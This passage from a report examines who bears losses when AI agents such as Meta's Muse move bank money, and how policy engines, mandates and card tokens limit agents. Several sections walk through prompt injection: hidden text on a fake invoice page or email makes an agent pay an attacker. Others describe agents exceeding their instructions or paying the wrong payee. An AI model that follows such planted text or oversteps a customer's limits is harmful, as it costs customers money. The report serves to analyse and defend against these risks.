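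Under Regulation Z, use of a card is unauthorized only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The rule has no exclusion for someone who received the card from the customer. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behavior gives others good reason to think the user is allowed to use the card. State law mostly decides whether a user had authority, and people who lend their cards tend to lose. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate with permission to spend up to $500, and the bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use didn't protect him.

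A customer whose agent overspends on a credit card would therefore probably have to pay, as would one who gave the agent a bank password. The card still has a practical advantage, because the customer can dispute a charge for the wrong amount, or for goods that never arrived, and doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A bad transfer from a checking account takes the customer's own money immediately, and a rent payment may bounce before the bank finishes investigating.

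### What the banks have put in their terms

JPMorgan's terms transferred liability to customers seven months before Dimon mentioned it. Under the section on AI agents in the version of its *Digital Services Agreement* dated 18 March 2026, if a customer lets an agent use their login, the bank will treat the agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally". The customer is responsible if the agent misreads an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The customer must also monitor the agent, and the bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid.

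Most of this matches Regulation E as it applies to a person who received a password from the customer. But another sentence in the agreement, in capital letters, makes customers accept "the entire risk" of fraudulent or unauthorized use of their login. For a consumer account, that contradicts the $50 and $500 limits, so the bank can't enforce it as written. It is more enforceable against a small business, which Regulation E doesn't protect.

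The March agreement assumes that customers may use agents at their own risk, but it lets the bank cut agents off without notice. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website also require an agent to identify itself at all times and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The *Digital Services Agreement* defines agents broadly enough to include "non-autonomous" software, so the definition could cover the simple script behind an old budgeting app. The agreement separately makes customers responsible for anything that data aggregators do with their logins.

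Citi added its own section on AI agents to its online user agreement in November 2026. The section cautions customers against using third-party agents in their accounts. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even if it acts against the customer's instructions. Citi also treats a transfer as authorized if the agent's maker leaks the customer's password and a stranger uses it.

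That last term almost certainly conflicts with Regulation E. Its exclusion covers only the person to whom the customer gave the password, not the stranger. In the new section, Citi's sentence about agents' errors and excesses is limited by "applicable law", but its sentence about leaks isn't. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act still overrides the sentence about leaks, but a customer who reads only Citi's terms wouldn't know that and might never ask for a refund.

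Citi's new terms on agents' errors don't apply to the AI tools it provides itself. If one of those tools paid the wrong person, the bank would probably be liable even without this exemption, because Regulation E requires a bank to correct its own incorrect transfers.

Other banks took similar steps. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report of 18 November that PNC had changed its terms that day and that Citizens had emailed customers a similar warning. TechCrunch also reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October, and that the banks said they wouldn't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. A bank may refuse to refund many of those transactions, but it must still investigate a consumer's claim that one was unauthorized.

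*Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes the banks as telling customers they are on their own if an agent gets hacked or makes a mistake. That is close to the law on mistakes, but probably wrong for many hacks.

### A $3,000 loss in four cases

Suppose a customer has given Muse the password to a consumer checking account, and the bank's detector fails to detect Muse. Muse or a thief then sends $3,000 from the account through the bank's bill-payment page. The customer notices and reports the loss the next day.

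| What happened | Customer's loss under Regulation E | Customer's loss under the banks' terms |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ordered the payment and regrets it | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Muse paid the wrong payee | Probably $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hidden text on a web page made Muse pay an attacker | Unsettled: $3,000, or at most $50 | $3,000 |
| A thief stole the password from Meta | At most $50 | $3,000 at Citi, and apparently at JPMorgan |

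Suppose the customer told Muse to pay a $3,000 deposit on a vacation rental and then found a cheaper one. The bank owes nothing because the customer authorized the payment, just as if they had made it themselves. The customer can only ask the owner for a refund. The bank usually owes nothing even if the rental turns out to be a scam, because the customer chose to send the money, even though they were deceived.

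If Muse was supposed to pay a roofer called Miller but chose a saved dentist of the same name, the law would probably still leave the customer with the loss, even though the customer never wanted that payment. The reasons given above still apply, and the banks' terms add little protection. But the customer can ask the bank to try to recover the money, and someone who receives a payment by mistake generally has no right to keep it. If the dentist refuses to return it, the customer can take a $3,000 claim to small claims court in most states.

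The case of the misled agent is the most likely of the four to produce a serious lawsuit. Suppose an attacker hides text on a fake invoice page to make Muse add the attacker as a payee and send $3,000. The customer would argue that the attacker started the transfer, using Muse as a device, and that the transfer was unauthorized because the attacker had no authority and never received the password from the customer. The bank would answer that Muse started the transfer with a password the customer had supplied, and that misleading Muse is no different from misleading a nephew to whom the customer had given the password.

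Both comparisons have some force. If malicious software took over a customer's computer and sent money to its author, the author would have started the transfer, and it would be unauthorized. If a criminal tricked a nephew who had permission to pay the customer's bills into sending money, the nephew would have started the transfer. Muse is more like the hijacked computer when the hidden text specifies the payee and the amount, and more like the nephew when the text only makes a bad product look attractive and Muse chooses to buy it. The bank can argue that Muse had permission to make payments, which malicious software never has, while the customer can argue that Muse isn't a person who could have started the transfer in its own right.

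Evidence would be a problem for both sides. The bank's records would show a correct password, a new payee and a payment of $3,000. The instructions and the text of the fake page would be in Meta's records, if anywhere. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same difficulty with shopping agents, where a bank may see what the agent spends but not what the shopper authorized. A bank that can't get Meta's records may struggle to prove that the customer authorized the payment. JPMorgan tries to deal with this in its agreement by treating the agent's actions as evidence of authorization. A contract can't remove the bank's legal burden of proof, but a court or arbitrator may give the clause some weight.

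The stolen password is the clearest conflict between law and contract. The customer gave the password to Meta, and the thief took it from there. By law, the customer owes at most $50, and the bank bears the other $2,950. If the customer learned of the breach from Meta and waited a week to tell the bank, the customer's share could rise to $500. Under Citi's terms, the customer would owe the full $3,000. JPMorgan's section on agents doesn't mention theft from the agent's maker, but its clause on "the entire risk" would also make the customer bear the full loss if it were enforceable.

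These results assume that the customer hasn't told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers. A call the day before would make the payment to the wrong payee an unauthorized transfer if Meta is considered to have made it. If Muse is considered only a tool, the call might not help, because consumers can't revoke their own authority. The dispute over the word "person" could therefore decide who pays. Customers are safer if they change their password as well as call.

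### Claims against the agent's maker

Regulation E mainly divides losses between the customer and the bank that holds the account. It could also cover a company such as Meta, under a provision for companies that offer transfers from accounts they don't hold. OBA, discussing payment apps, says the provision applies to a company that issues its own access device, such as an app login, and has no agreement with the bank about the transfers. Such a company takes on most of the duties the bank would otherwise have, including investigating errors and refunding unauthorized transfers.

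An agent that pays bills with a bank password fits part of this description well. Its user instructs it through Meta's app, and Meta uses the password because it has no agreement with the bank to make payments. If a court applied the provision, customers would have a claim against Meta, and largely not against JPMorgan, after a theft or perhaps a prompt injection.

Meta would have good arguments against this. Muse is a general assistant, not a payment service, and the bank's own password opens the account. The provision also wouldn't help a customer whose agent chose the wrong payee, because the payment would still have to count as an error under the rule. No court seems to have decided whether the provision covers AI agents.

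Customers could instead sue under ordinary state law, for example by claiming that Meta was negligent in storing passwords or in releasing an agent that hidden text could mislead. Makers of consumer software usually limit such claims in their terms. A $3,000 loss is large for most households but rarely justifies hiring a lawyer, so a breach that affects thousands of people is more likely to reach court than a single wrong payment.

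JPMorgan has also tried to make the companies behind agents cover its losses. Under its website terms, anyone who uses the site to reach someone else's account data agrees to pay for losses the bank suffers as a result. If the company that accessed the data has a breach, those losses include the cost of investigating it, notifying customers and providing credit monitoring. The bank treats accessing the data as accepting the terms. Meta has enough money to be worth suing, but it could dispute that it accepted the terms, since it may never have agreed to them in the ordinary sense.

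The *Digital Services Agreement* similarly requires customers to cover the bank's losses, including lawyers' fees, if a third party makes a claim over what their agent did. Suppose Muse sends a stranger the records of a shared account, and the other account holder sues the bank. JPMorgan could then ask the customer who let Muse in to pay for the case. The costs could be much larger than a mistaken payment, and few people would expect to owe them when they ask software to deal with their bills.

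There is a practical case for making an agent's maker bear more of the loss when the agent makes a mistake. Meta can change both the model and the approval screen, while the customer can't repair the model and the bank can't see the customer's instructions. A company that had to refund wrong payments would have a strong reason to make fewer of them, and could spread the cost over all its users. But customers might give vaguer instructions, or approve payments without looking, if someone else always paid. A maker could address this by refunding only payments that differed from what the approval screen showed.

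### The banks' reasons and the regulators' interest

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* grew out of a fall 2025 symposium on consumer protection and payments by agents. In June 2026, who absorbs the loss when an agent makes a mistake was still an open question, according to panelists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said that banks have to stop every fraudulent transaction, while a fraudster needs only one to succeed.

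Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America will keep its limit on agents until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes. The bank is also working with agent providers to prevent cases in which customers can't trace money an agent has moved. According to Inteligencia, Citi's spokesperson gave a narrower reason for Citi's new terms, saying the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials".

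Banks have a fair objection to refunding every payment a customer blames on an agent's mistake. Some customers would blame agents for purchases they regretted, and the bank couldn't check. Even honest customers may not remember exactly what they asked for. The objection doesn't apply when a thief uses a stolen password. The bank decides what proof of identity to require for a $3,000 payment to a new payee, so it has some power to stop the thief, while the customer has almost none once the password has left Meta's vault.

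Inteligencia objects to Citi's exemption for its own tools because it makes the customer's risk from the same task depend on whose software does it. Citi can defend part of the difference, because it can test and correct its own tools. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agent to a competitor's, even if it is no safer. An overstated warning about leaked passwords strengthens that effect by making outside agents look riskier than they are under the law.

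Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance during the year, and that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to take the opposite approach.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable through their terms. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive practices by banks, and a bank can break that law without enforcing a term. If Citi tells customers that they have authorized whatever a thief does with a leaked password, and some of them give up valid claims for $2,950, they lose that money even if no court has upheld the clause.

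Arbitration makes the regulators' role more important. JPMorgan's agreement lets either side send a dispute over its digital services to binding arbitration, and it bars class actions. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 60 days of accepting the agreement or use small claims court. Disputes about the account itself follow the separate account agreement. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind later cases, so years could pass before an appeals court rules on what counts as a person or on who started a transfer that an agent made because of hidden text.

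The CFPB could answer these questions sooner by amending its official interpretation. It could confirm that a customer has not furnished a password to a thief who steals it from an agent's maker, which would change little except what banks tell their customers. A ruling that hidden instructions count as fraud would be more contentious, because it would move losses to banks that had tried to keep the agents out. Banks would then have a stronger reason to block password logins and to require the customer's own approval before money goes to a new payee.

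## Whether the block protects the bank's cheap deposits

Blocking outside agents may also help JPMorgan keep deposits on which it pays almost no interest. A personal agent could move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account without any effort from the customer, and bank shares fell in September 2026 as investors began to take that possibility seriously. Some critics suspect that the bank's security argument is a pretext. That is hard to believe for the block on password logins, which does little to stop money from leaving. Protecting deposits is a more plausible reason for JPMorgan not to offer agents an official way to start a payment.

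### What the bank earns from an idle balance

Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1%, the US average. The bank pays $10 a year in interest. If it lends or invests the money at 4%, it earns $400, and the remaining $390 goes toward branches, staff, fraud losses and profit. The difference between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays is called net interest income. On the October earnings call, JPMorgan forecast about $25.5 billion in net interest income for the fourth quarter, excluding its markets business, 金融界 reported. The bank's total revenue in the third quarter was $50.9 billion.

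Many customers know they could earn more elsewhere but never get around to moving their money. Opening another account takes time, a small balance earns little extra interest, and a badly timed transfer can make a rent payment bounce. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that put the interest-free deposits of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo at about $1.6 trillion. Households and businesses need some of that money for bills and wages, so not all of it is idle.

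A bank can also limit a good rate to customers who ask for it. Chase's *Earn 3.60% APY* advertised a Premium Deposit at that rate in 2025 to customers with a JPMorgan brokerage account. Cash didn't move into it automatically, and customers needed at least $50,000 to start. Someone who left $50,000 in a checking account at 0.1% gave up $1,750 a year.

Deposit beta is the share of a change in market interest rates that a bank passes on to depositors. If market rates rise by one percentage point and the bank raises its deposit rate by 0.2 points, the beta is 20%. A customer with $10,000 on deposit gets $20 more a year, and the bank can earn up to $80 more.

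*The Deposits Channel of Monetary Policy* (2017), by Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl, found that when the Federal Reserve raises rates, US banks widen the gap between market rates and deposit rates, and some deposits leave. The gap widened more where fewer banks competed. *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (2024), by Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales, found that deposits left faster, and deposit costs rose more, at banks with digital platforms. Both results suggest that agents would push betas up by making it easier to compare banks and to leave one.

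JPMorgan currently benefits from a low beta on consumer deposits. Barnum said on the October call that it was below what the bank's model assumed, so rising rates would help the bank slightly more than its published risk measure implied. He expected net interest income outside the markets business to reach about $107 billion in 2027, roughly $5 billion above its current pace, and attributed about a quarter of the increase to higher interest rates.

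### Slok's "agentic bank run"

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published the best-known warning on 27 September 2026. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* predicts that agents such as Muse may soon be able to move a household's spare cash automatically to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. According to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), Slok named the online lender SoFi, which paid 4.5%, as one possible destination. He wrote that if every household used an agent this way, banks could lose much of the cheap deposits they use to make loans, which would be a problem for the whole financial system.

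On $10,000, the customer's interest would rise from $10 a year to between $330 and $500. But an agent would have to leave some money in checking for bills. *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, a Substack essay, describes an instruction to keep $1,000 in checking, move anything above that into savings, and bring money back when the balance runs low. Moving $9,000 would earn the customer an extra $288 to $441 a year.

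The calculations for JPMorgan below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that the bank has $1 trillion of consumer deposits (a round number close to the real one), that all of them pay 0.1% interest, and that the bank replaces any withdrawn deposits by borrowing at the rate its customers now get elsewhere.

| Share of deposits that agents move | Amount moved | Added yearly cost at 3.3% | Added yearly cost at 5% |
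|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 25% | $250 billion | $8.0 billion | $12.3 billion |

Losing 10% would cost 3% to 5% of the net interest income Barnum forecast for 2027, a significant but manageable loss. The cost would probably be lower, because part of the $1 trillion is already in savings products that pay more than 0.1%, and the best advertised rates often come with conditions.

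The bank could lose more by trying to keep the money. Suppose 10% has left and JPMorgan raises its rate from 0.1% to 1% to stop the rest from following. It would pay an extra $8.1 billion a year on the remaining $900 billion, most of it to customers who weren't going to move. That is more than it lost on the money that left. The bank would rather offer better rates only to the few customers who are likely to leave, but agents make that harder because with them any customer might leave.

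"Bank run" is a misleading name for customers moving their money to earn 4.5%, because they aren't acting out of fear that the bank will fail. In an ordinary run, that fear drives withdrawals, and each withdrawal gives others more reason to hurry. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, argues that agents threaten bank profits long before they threaten deposits, because most of the cash never leaves the banking system. A dollar that moves from Chase to an online bank is still a deposit that the new bank can lend, but the new bank has to pay more for it, so borrowers may pay more too.

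Many withdrawals could still happen together, as in a real run, if millions of agents followed the same rule. For example, if they all moved money whenever another account paid two points more, a single rate change could trigger all of them in the same week.

The consultancy McKinsey has estimated the total at stake both as yearly bank income and as deposit balances, so the two figures aren't comparable. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) cites a base case in which agents put $65 billion of banks' net interest income on household and business deposits at risk. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites £700 billion in balances that could leave low-interest accounts in Britain.

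### Why Barnum and Scharf were not alarmed

Barnum told analysts on the October call that agents combine two pressures the bank has long faced, from some customers who move money in search of yield and from fintech companies that try to win them over with better apps. JPMorgan's response is to compete to be a customer's main bank, the one that receives their salary and pays their bills, rather than to pursue all the money that customers move for a higher rate. He said the competition was real and the bank wasn't complacent, but he liked its position after decades of investment in branches and customers' trust. The consumer bank has more than 5,000 branches (Lake, 2026, *Letter to Shareholders*).

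中财网 reports that Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear completely overblown on the bank's call the same day. He argued that accounts with higher rates have long existed and that customers who want one can quickly switch online.

Both had shareholders to reassure, but the evidence partly supports them. JPMorgan's consumer deposits grew 4% over the year, although that period included only a few weeks of Muse. According to MarketBeat, a 2025 analysis by the JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, found that Americans were already moving money out of checking and savings accounts into money market funds, certificates of deposit and brokerage accounts. Customers had been seeking better rates without an agent's help, and the bank remained very profitable.

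The same finding can support Slok. If the people who care about rates have already moved, those who remain are mostly people who never bother, and an agent would change their behavior. Scharf's point that switching is already easy doesn't answer this, because even a few minutes of effort has deterred these customers for years. Ebrahim Poonawala, the analyst whose question led to Dimon's remark, had made a similar argument in a September report that 金融界 quotes. He wrote that a chatbot can only tell customers that their cash earns too little, while an agent can find the idle cash, compare yields and move it.

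*AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* cites the Chinese precedent of Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that savers could reach with a single tap in an app they already had. Chinese savers knew about higher yields before 2013, but they moved their money only when it became that easy. A third or more of the population came to use the fund, and banks' margins shrank. The comparison exaggerates the danger to American banks, because Chinese regulators capped deposit rates at the time, so banks there could do little to compete. JPMorgan can raise its rates if it decides that losing deposits would cost more.

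People also have to trust an agent with their savings before it can move them. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI power users relied on AI as their main tool for managing money, but power users are the people most likely to do so. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and to depositors' inertia, which applies to setting up an agent as much as to opening a savings account. *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* (Vigna, 2026) concedes that Slok may be premature, though not by much. That seems about right, because Slok's condition that every household uses an agent is a long way off, but the table shows that a bank would notice the cost well before then.

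### The fall in bank shares

Bank shares dropped on 22 September, two weeks after Muse came out. JPMorgan fell 3.4%, its worst day since July, and Wells Fargo fell 3.9%, as 鲍 reports in *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪”*. Bank of America fell 3% and Citi 2%. The brokers Schwab and LPL Financial each fell more than 6%. According to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026), the financial companies in the S&P 500 lost almost 2% while the whole index barely moved. Meta's shares had jumped 11% the day before.

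The larger fall at brokers makes sense if investors were worried about idle cash. Brokers earn interest on the cash in brokerage accounts, and Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, told reporters that an agent working around the clock might use up that cash.

Banks had other troubles that month. Bank of America's chief executive had said third-quarter trading revenue would be roughly flat, Wells Fargo's finance chief expected growth to slow, and a flatter yield curve was shrinking the gap between what banks earn on long loans and pay on short deposits. But these problems don't explain why the insurer Allstate fell 5.5% and the gym chain Planet Fitness fell 9.5% on the same day. A basket of companies that Goldman Sachs had chosen because they profit from customers' inertia also had its worst day in six months, so Muse was probably a large part of the reason.

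Slok's warning can't have caused the drop, because he published it five days later. The drop also doesn't show that deposits were leaving. But it does mean that JPMorgan's executives knew, three weeks before Dimon's remark, that investors saw personal agents as a threat to the bank's profits. Barnum acknowledged on the call that bank shares had reacted a little to the launches.

### Smart Cash, JPMorgan's own version

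Months before Muse existed, JPMorgan had announced a product that does part of what Slok feared. Dimon (2026) introduced Smart Cash in his April *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders*, in a passage quoted by Crane Data (2026), which covers money market funds. The tool would move spare checking money into higher-yielding brokerage products, and later AI would predict upcoming bills and do the client's budgeting.

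An analyst asked that month whether such tools would put pressure on deposits and raise deposit betas. Dimon acknowledged that Smart Cash "may squeeze some margin somewhere" and quoted Jeff Bezos's line, "Your margin is my opportunity." Barnum called the tool an experiment for a very small subset of clients, particularly those with investments. JPMorgan hoped to win a larger share of those clients' investment money.

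When Smart Cash moves $9,000 out of checking, the bank loses most of its spread on that money. But JPMorgan keeps the customer and the money, and can earn a fee on the investment. If Muse moved the same $9,000 to SoFi, JPMorgan would lose all of that, and perhaps the customer's next mortgage. Mukherjee argues that a bank can likewise keep corporate clients and their deposits by supplying the agent.

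Smart Cash weakens the simplest accusation against JPMorgan, that it wants customers to leave their cash idle. The bank was itself willing to give up some cheap deposits, and it said so before the public argument over Muse began. But it chose which customers to offer the tool to and where their money would go. A customer with $10,000 in checking and no investments doesn't appear to be among the intended users, and the bank still makes hundreds of dollars a year if that customer leaves the money there.

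### Whether security is a pretext

The Business Index asked whether Dimon's warning was a public service or the work of "a very well-paid bodyguard". International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) discussed the limits on agents alongside banks' fights over crypto charters and stablecoin rewards. Stablecoins are digital tokens tied to the dollar, and they also compete for deposits.

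The password block is a poor way for JPMorgan to hold on to deposits, because it stops an agent from sending money from inside a Chase account but doesn't stop another bank from collecting it. An agent can read the Chase balance through Plaid, which JPMorgan allows, and then ask the customer's savings bank to collect $9,000 by ACH, the way an electricity company collects a bill. The agent needs permission to act only at the savings bank, which has good reason to welcome the deposit. The customer does have to open and link the savings account first, and ACH transfers can take a day or more.

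Other facts suggest that the motive is security. The bank objects to an agent using a password even to check a balance, which takes no deposits away. JPMorgan warned customers about agents in its terms in March, six months before Muse. The laboratory evidence on prompt injection would worry even a bank that paid 5% on every account and so had no cheap deposits to protect. And JPMorgan endorsed a connection that lets Muse see how little interest a customer earns, which it would have tried to prevent if its main concern were keeping customers ignorant.

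The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger for payments. JPMorgan had named no way for an outside agent to send money, even if the customer approved each transfer. Yet it already accepts such orders in Britain, and Mercury accepts transfer requests from agents in the United States. JPMorgan was also testing its own tool for moving idle cash at the time. The 2025 dispute over data fees had already shown that it would use its control of access to improve its commercial position. Dimon's refusal also came in an answer about competition from agents, though the analyst had asked about rogue agents in the same question.

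Much of what the banks did in October could serve either to prevent fraud or to keep deposits, including the view-only limit that PYMNTS found at several of them. Fraud does the most damage through payments, which are also how deposits leave. The banks' agreement doesn't show which motive is behind the limits, because they share the same risks and the same interest in cheap deposits. Hong says the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. It lets them place trades that users approve, but not withdraw money. Scalable plainly wants customers who use agents, so its limit looks like caution, but it also keeps money on the platform.

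What JPMorgan does later would be better evidence than its statements, and its talks with AI companies could show which motive matters more to it.

| What JPMorgan decides | Points to security | Points to protecting deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Which transfers an approved agent may request | Lets it move cash to the customer's own account at another bank, with confirmation | Lets it pay bills and shops, but not move savings elsewhere |
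| Which agents it approves | Publishes tests that Smart Cash must also pass | Approves agents case by case and rejects those that compare savings rates |
| What it charges for balance checks | Sets a price close to its costs | Sets a price that makes frequent checks uneconomic |
| How it treats ACH debits from savings banks | Delays those that show signs of fraud | Delays them whenever an agent arranged them |

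The types of transfer JPMorgan let agents make first would be the most revealing evidence of whether it was mainly worried about fraud or deposits. Sending $9,000 to an account in the customer's own name at another bank is usually safer than sending it to a new payee, because a thief gains nothing unless they control the other account too. A bank worried mainly about fraud would therefore allow that transfer early, after checking who owns the receiving account. If its main worry were deposits, it would allow that transfer last, after payments such as a $140 electricity bill, which take less money out of the bank and which the customer would have made anyway.

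A bank can have a good reason to refuse password logins and also be glad to keep the deposits, so proof of a mixed motive wouldn't make the security concern false. The motive matters more for how soon the bank builds a payment route, since a bank that profits from not having one has less reason to hurry.

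## How agents can be allowed to spend or trade within limits

An agent can pay a bill without controlling the account if it requests the payment and separate software at the bank or card network decides whether to send the money. Card networks and brokers had versions of this in use by late 2026, but JPMorgan was still discussing one for its customers' outside agents. In November it was blocking agents that shopped with a customer's Chase card number, and in December it was talking to technology companies about a direct way for their agents to use Chase cards. The talks follow from what Dimon said in October. Limits of this kind can prevent most large losses, though a customer can still approve a bad payment.

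### Limits that don't depend on the agent

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the electricity bill and never to spend more than $200. The AI model could still send $2,000, for instance after a prompt injection. Stricter wording makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the bank's own software rejects any payment over $200, an attacker can't use clever wording to get a larger one approved, because the software only compares numbers and doesn't interpret language.

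Engineers call software that applies such rules a policy engine. JPMorgan already recommends the idea for corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash. In an essay, the bank proposes writing rules on approval thresholds and payment holds as computer code, so that the system blocks a forbidden action before it happens. Agents would act alone within limits the company sets in advance, and people would decide the rest.

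JPMorganChase described similar controls for AI agents in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. These include defining each agent's identity and authority, giving it the least access it needs, enforcing the rules while it runs, and setting a threshold for escalating riskier actions. The comments show what kind of control the bank considers adequate, but they concern its own use of agents, and the essay concerns companies, so neither commits JPMorgan to anything for a customer who uses Muse.

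Applied to a customer's electricity bill, a policy engine could work like this:

1. The agent sends a request that names the payee, the amount and the account. It has no password or card number that would let it pay by itself.
2. The engine checks which agent sent the request, for example from a cryptographic signature, and whether the bank still accepts that agent.
3. It checks which customer the agent represents and whether that customer has withdrawn permission.
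4. It compares the request with the mandate, which is the record of what the customer authorized. A mandate might list the payees, the largest amount, the number of payments and an end date.
5. It looks for the usual signs of fraud, such as a payee that other customers have reported.
6. It sends the payment, refuses it or asks the customer, and records the decision.

The engine makes every check before money moves, and the agent has no other way to reach the money. To meet the second condition, even a bank that welcomes agents has to first block them from logging in with customers' passwords. Otherwise, an agent could respond to a refusal by logging in to the website and sending the payment there.

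A policy engine needs accurate records to make the right decision. J.P. Morgan warns that attackers will target the information agents rely on, with fake invoices and altered payee details. If a criminal changes the account number stored for the electricity company, the engine will approve a payment to the criminal because the name still matches. The essay also argues that a system does more damage by processing bad data unnoticed for hours than by stopping. An engine that can't read a customer's mandate should therefore refuse payments until it can, even if a bill is late.

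### What a mandate can record

Google's Agent Payments Protocol offers a standard format for mandates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes two kinds, both cryptographically signed. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions to the agent, such as a price limit, preferred shops and whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate confirms the specific purchase. The user can approve the cart, or the agent can go ahead if the purchase is within the limits.

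For example, a customer might ask for a silver phone costing at most $900. The Intent Mandate would record the color and price limit, and the Cart Mandate would record that the agent had chosen a particular silver phone at one shop for $849. If the agent bought a blue phone, anyone with both records could see the error. Banks otherwise lack this evidence. PYMNTS reports that a panel at The Clearing House's annual conference in November examined how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

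Vague instructions are harder to record. Michael Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at J.P. Morgan Payments, gave Tearsheet the example of asking an agent to "reorder office supplies". If the usual paper is out of stock, the agent may buy a more expensive brand because it treats availability as more important than cost. A mandate can cap the price, but it can't show whether the customer cared more about availability or cost. An executive discussing J.P. Morgan Payments' work with This Week in Fintech also asked what consent means when no person is present at the purchase. The best answer is probably to let customers give vague instructions for small purchases but require specific ones for large purchases.

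### A card number for one agent

Card companies can already apply some of these limits through agent tokens, which are substitute card numbers that are each issued for one agent. In April 2025, *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries* (O'Brien, 2025) reported on Visa's plans for shopping agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, according to American Banker.

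Early attempts reached few shops. OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in late 2025 and retired it in March 2026, after errors and a fee that put merchants off. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa had built its payment network into ChatGPT, letting the chatbot complete purchases at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa.

The details differ between networks, but an agent token generally works as follows:

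1. The customer adds a card to the agent's app. The bank that issued the card checks that the request comes from the customer, and the network creates a substitute number for that agent. The agent never receives the real one.
2. The customer sets limits, such as a budget, a list of shops or an end date.
3. The agent gives the substitute number to a shop. The network checks that the right agent is using it, finds the real card behind it and passes the request to the bank.
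4. The bank approves or declines the charge, as it would for any card, and may ask the customer first.
5. The customer can cancel the token at any time. The card itself keeps working, so the customer doesn't have to update every subscription that uses it.

An American Express spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in April that the company gives payment credentials only to verified agents and authenticates cardholders before they can use an agent. The company expects these checks to reduce disputes.

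Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Visa's rules require the company that lets users order through agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep records. OpenAI or Meta might therefore apply some of the limits itself. Enforcing a limit in ordinary code at Meta is a much better safeguard than putting it in Muse's prompt, but a thief who took over Meta's systems might be able to raise the limit. Having the network or the bank enforce it as well avoids that weakness.

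Suppose the electricity company takes cards, and a customer gives an agent a token that works only at that company, for at most $200, once a month. In March the agent finds a bill for $140 and submits the token. The agent is registered, the customer hasn't cancelled the token, and the payment is to the right company, under the limit and the first that month. The bank finds enough credit and no sign of fraud, so the payment goes through without the customer doing anything.

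In April a criminal emails the customer a fake notice, with hidden text telling AI agents to pay the bill through a new company. The text misleads the agent, which submits the token to the criminal's company for $140. The identity checks pass because the agent is still registered and the token is still valid. But the company isn't on the list, so the network or the bank refuses the charge.

The same rules would stop the agent from paying twice in a month after a page freezes, or from paying the full $310 balance when only $140 was due. They wouldn't stop it from paying the bill for the apartment the customer rents out, if the same company supplies both homes. A normal card request includes the shop and the amount but not the customer's utility account or the items in a basket, so the bank couldn't detect that mistake, or notice if the agent bought a blue phone instead of a silver one at the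 same price. The customer could lose at most $200 a month through this token.

### Chase cards, from the block to the talks

On 13 November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers had given them. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. Those banks may not have approved the practice; they may have failed to detect it or decided not to act. Citi had barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

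The block extended JPMorgan's rule on passwords to card numbers. Both are secrets that, once a customer gives them to an agent, work equally well for anyone else who obtains them. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported that a group of global banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. If an agent types a real card number into a fake shop, a criminal can use it elsewhere, whereas a token restricted to that agent would be of little use to the criminal.

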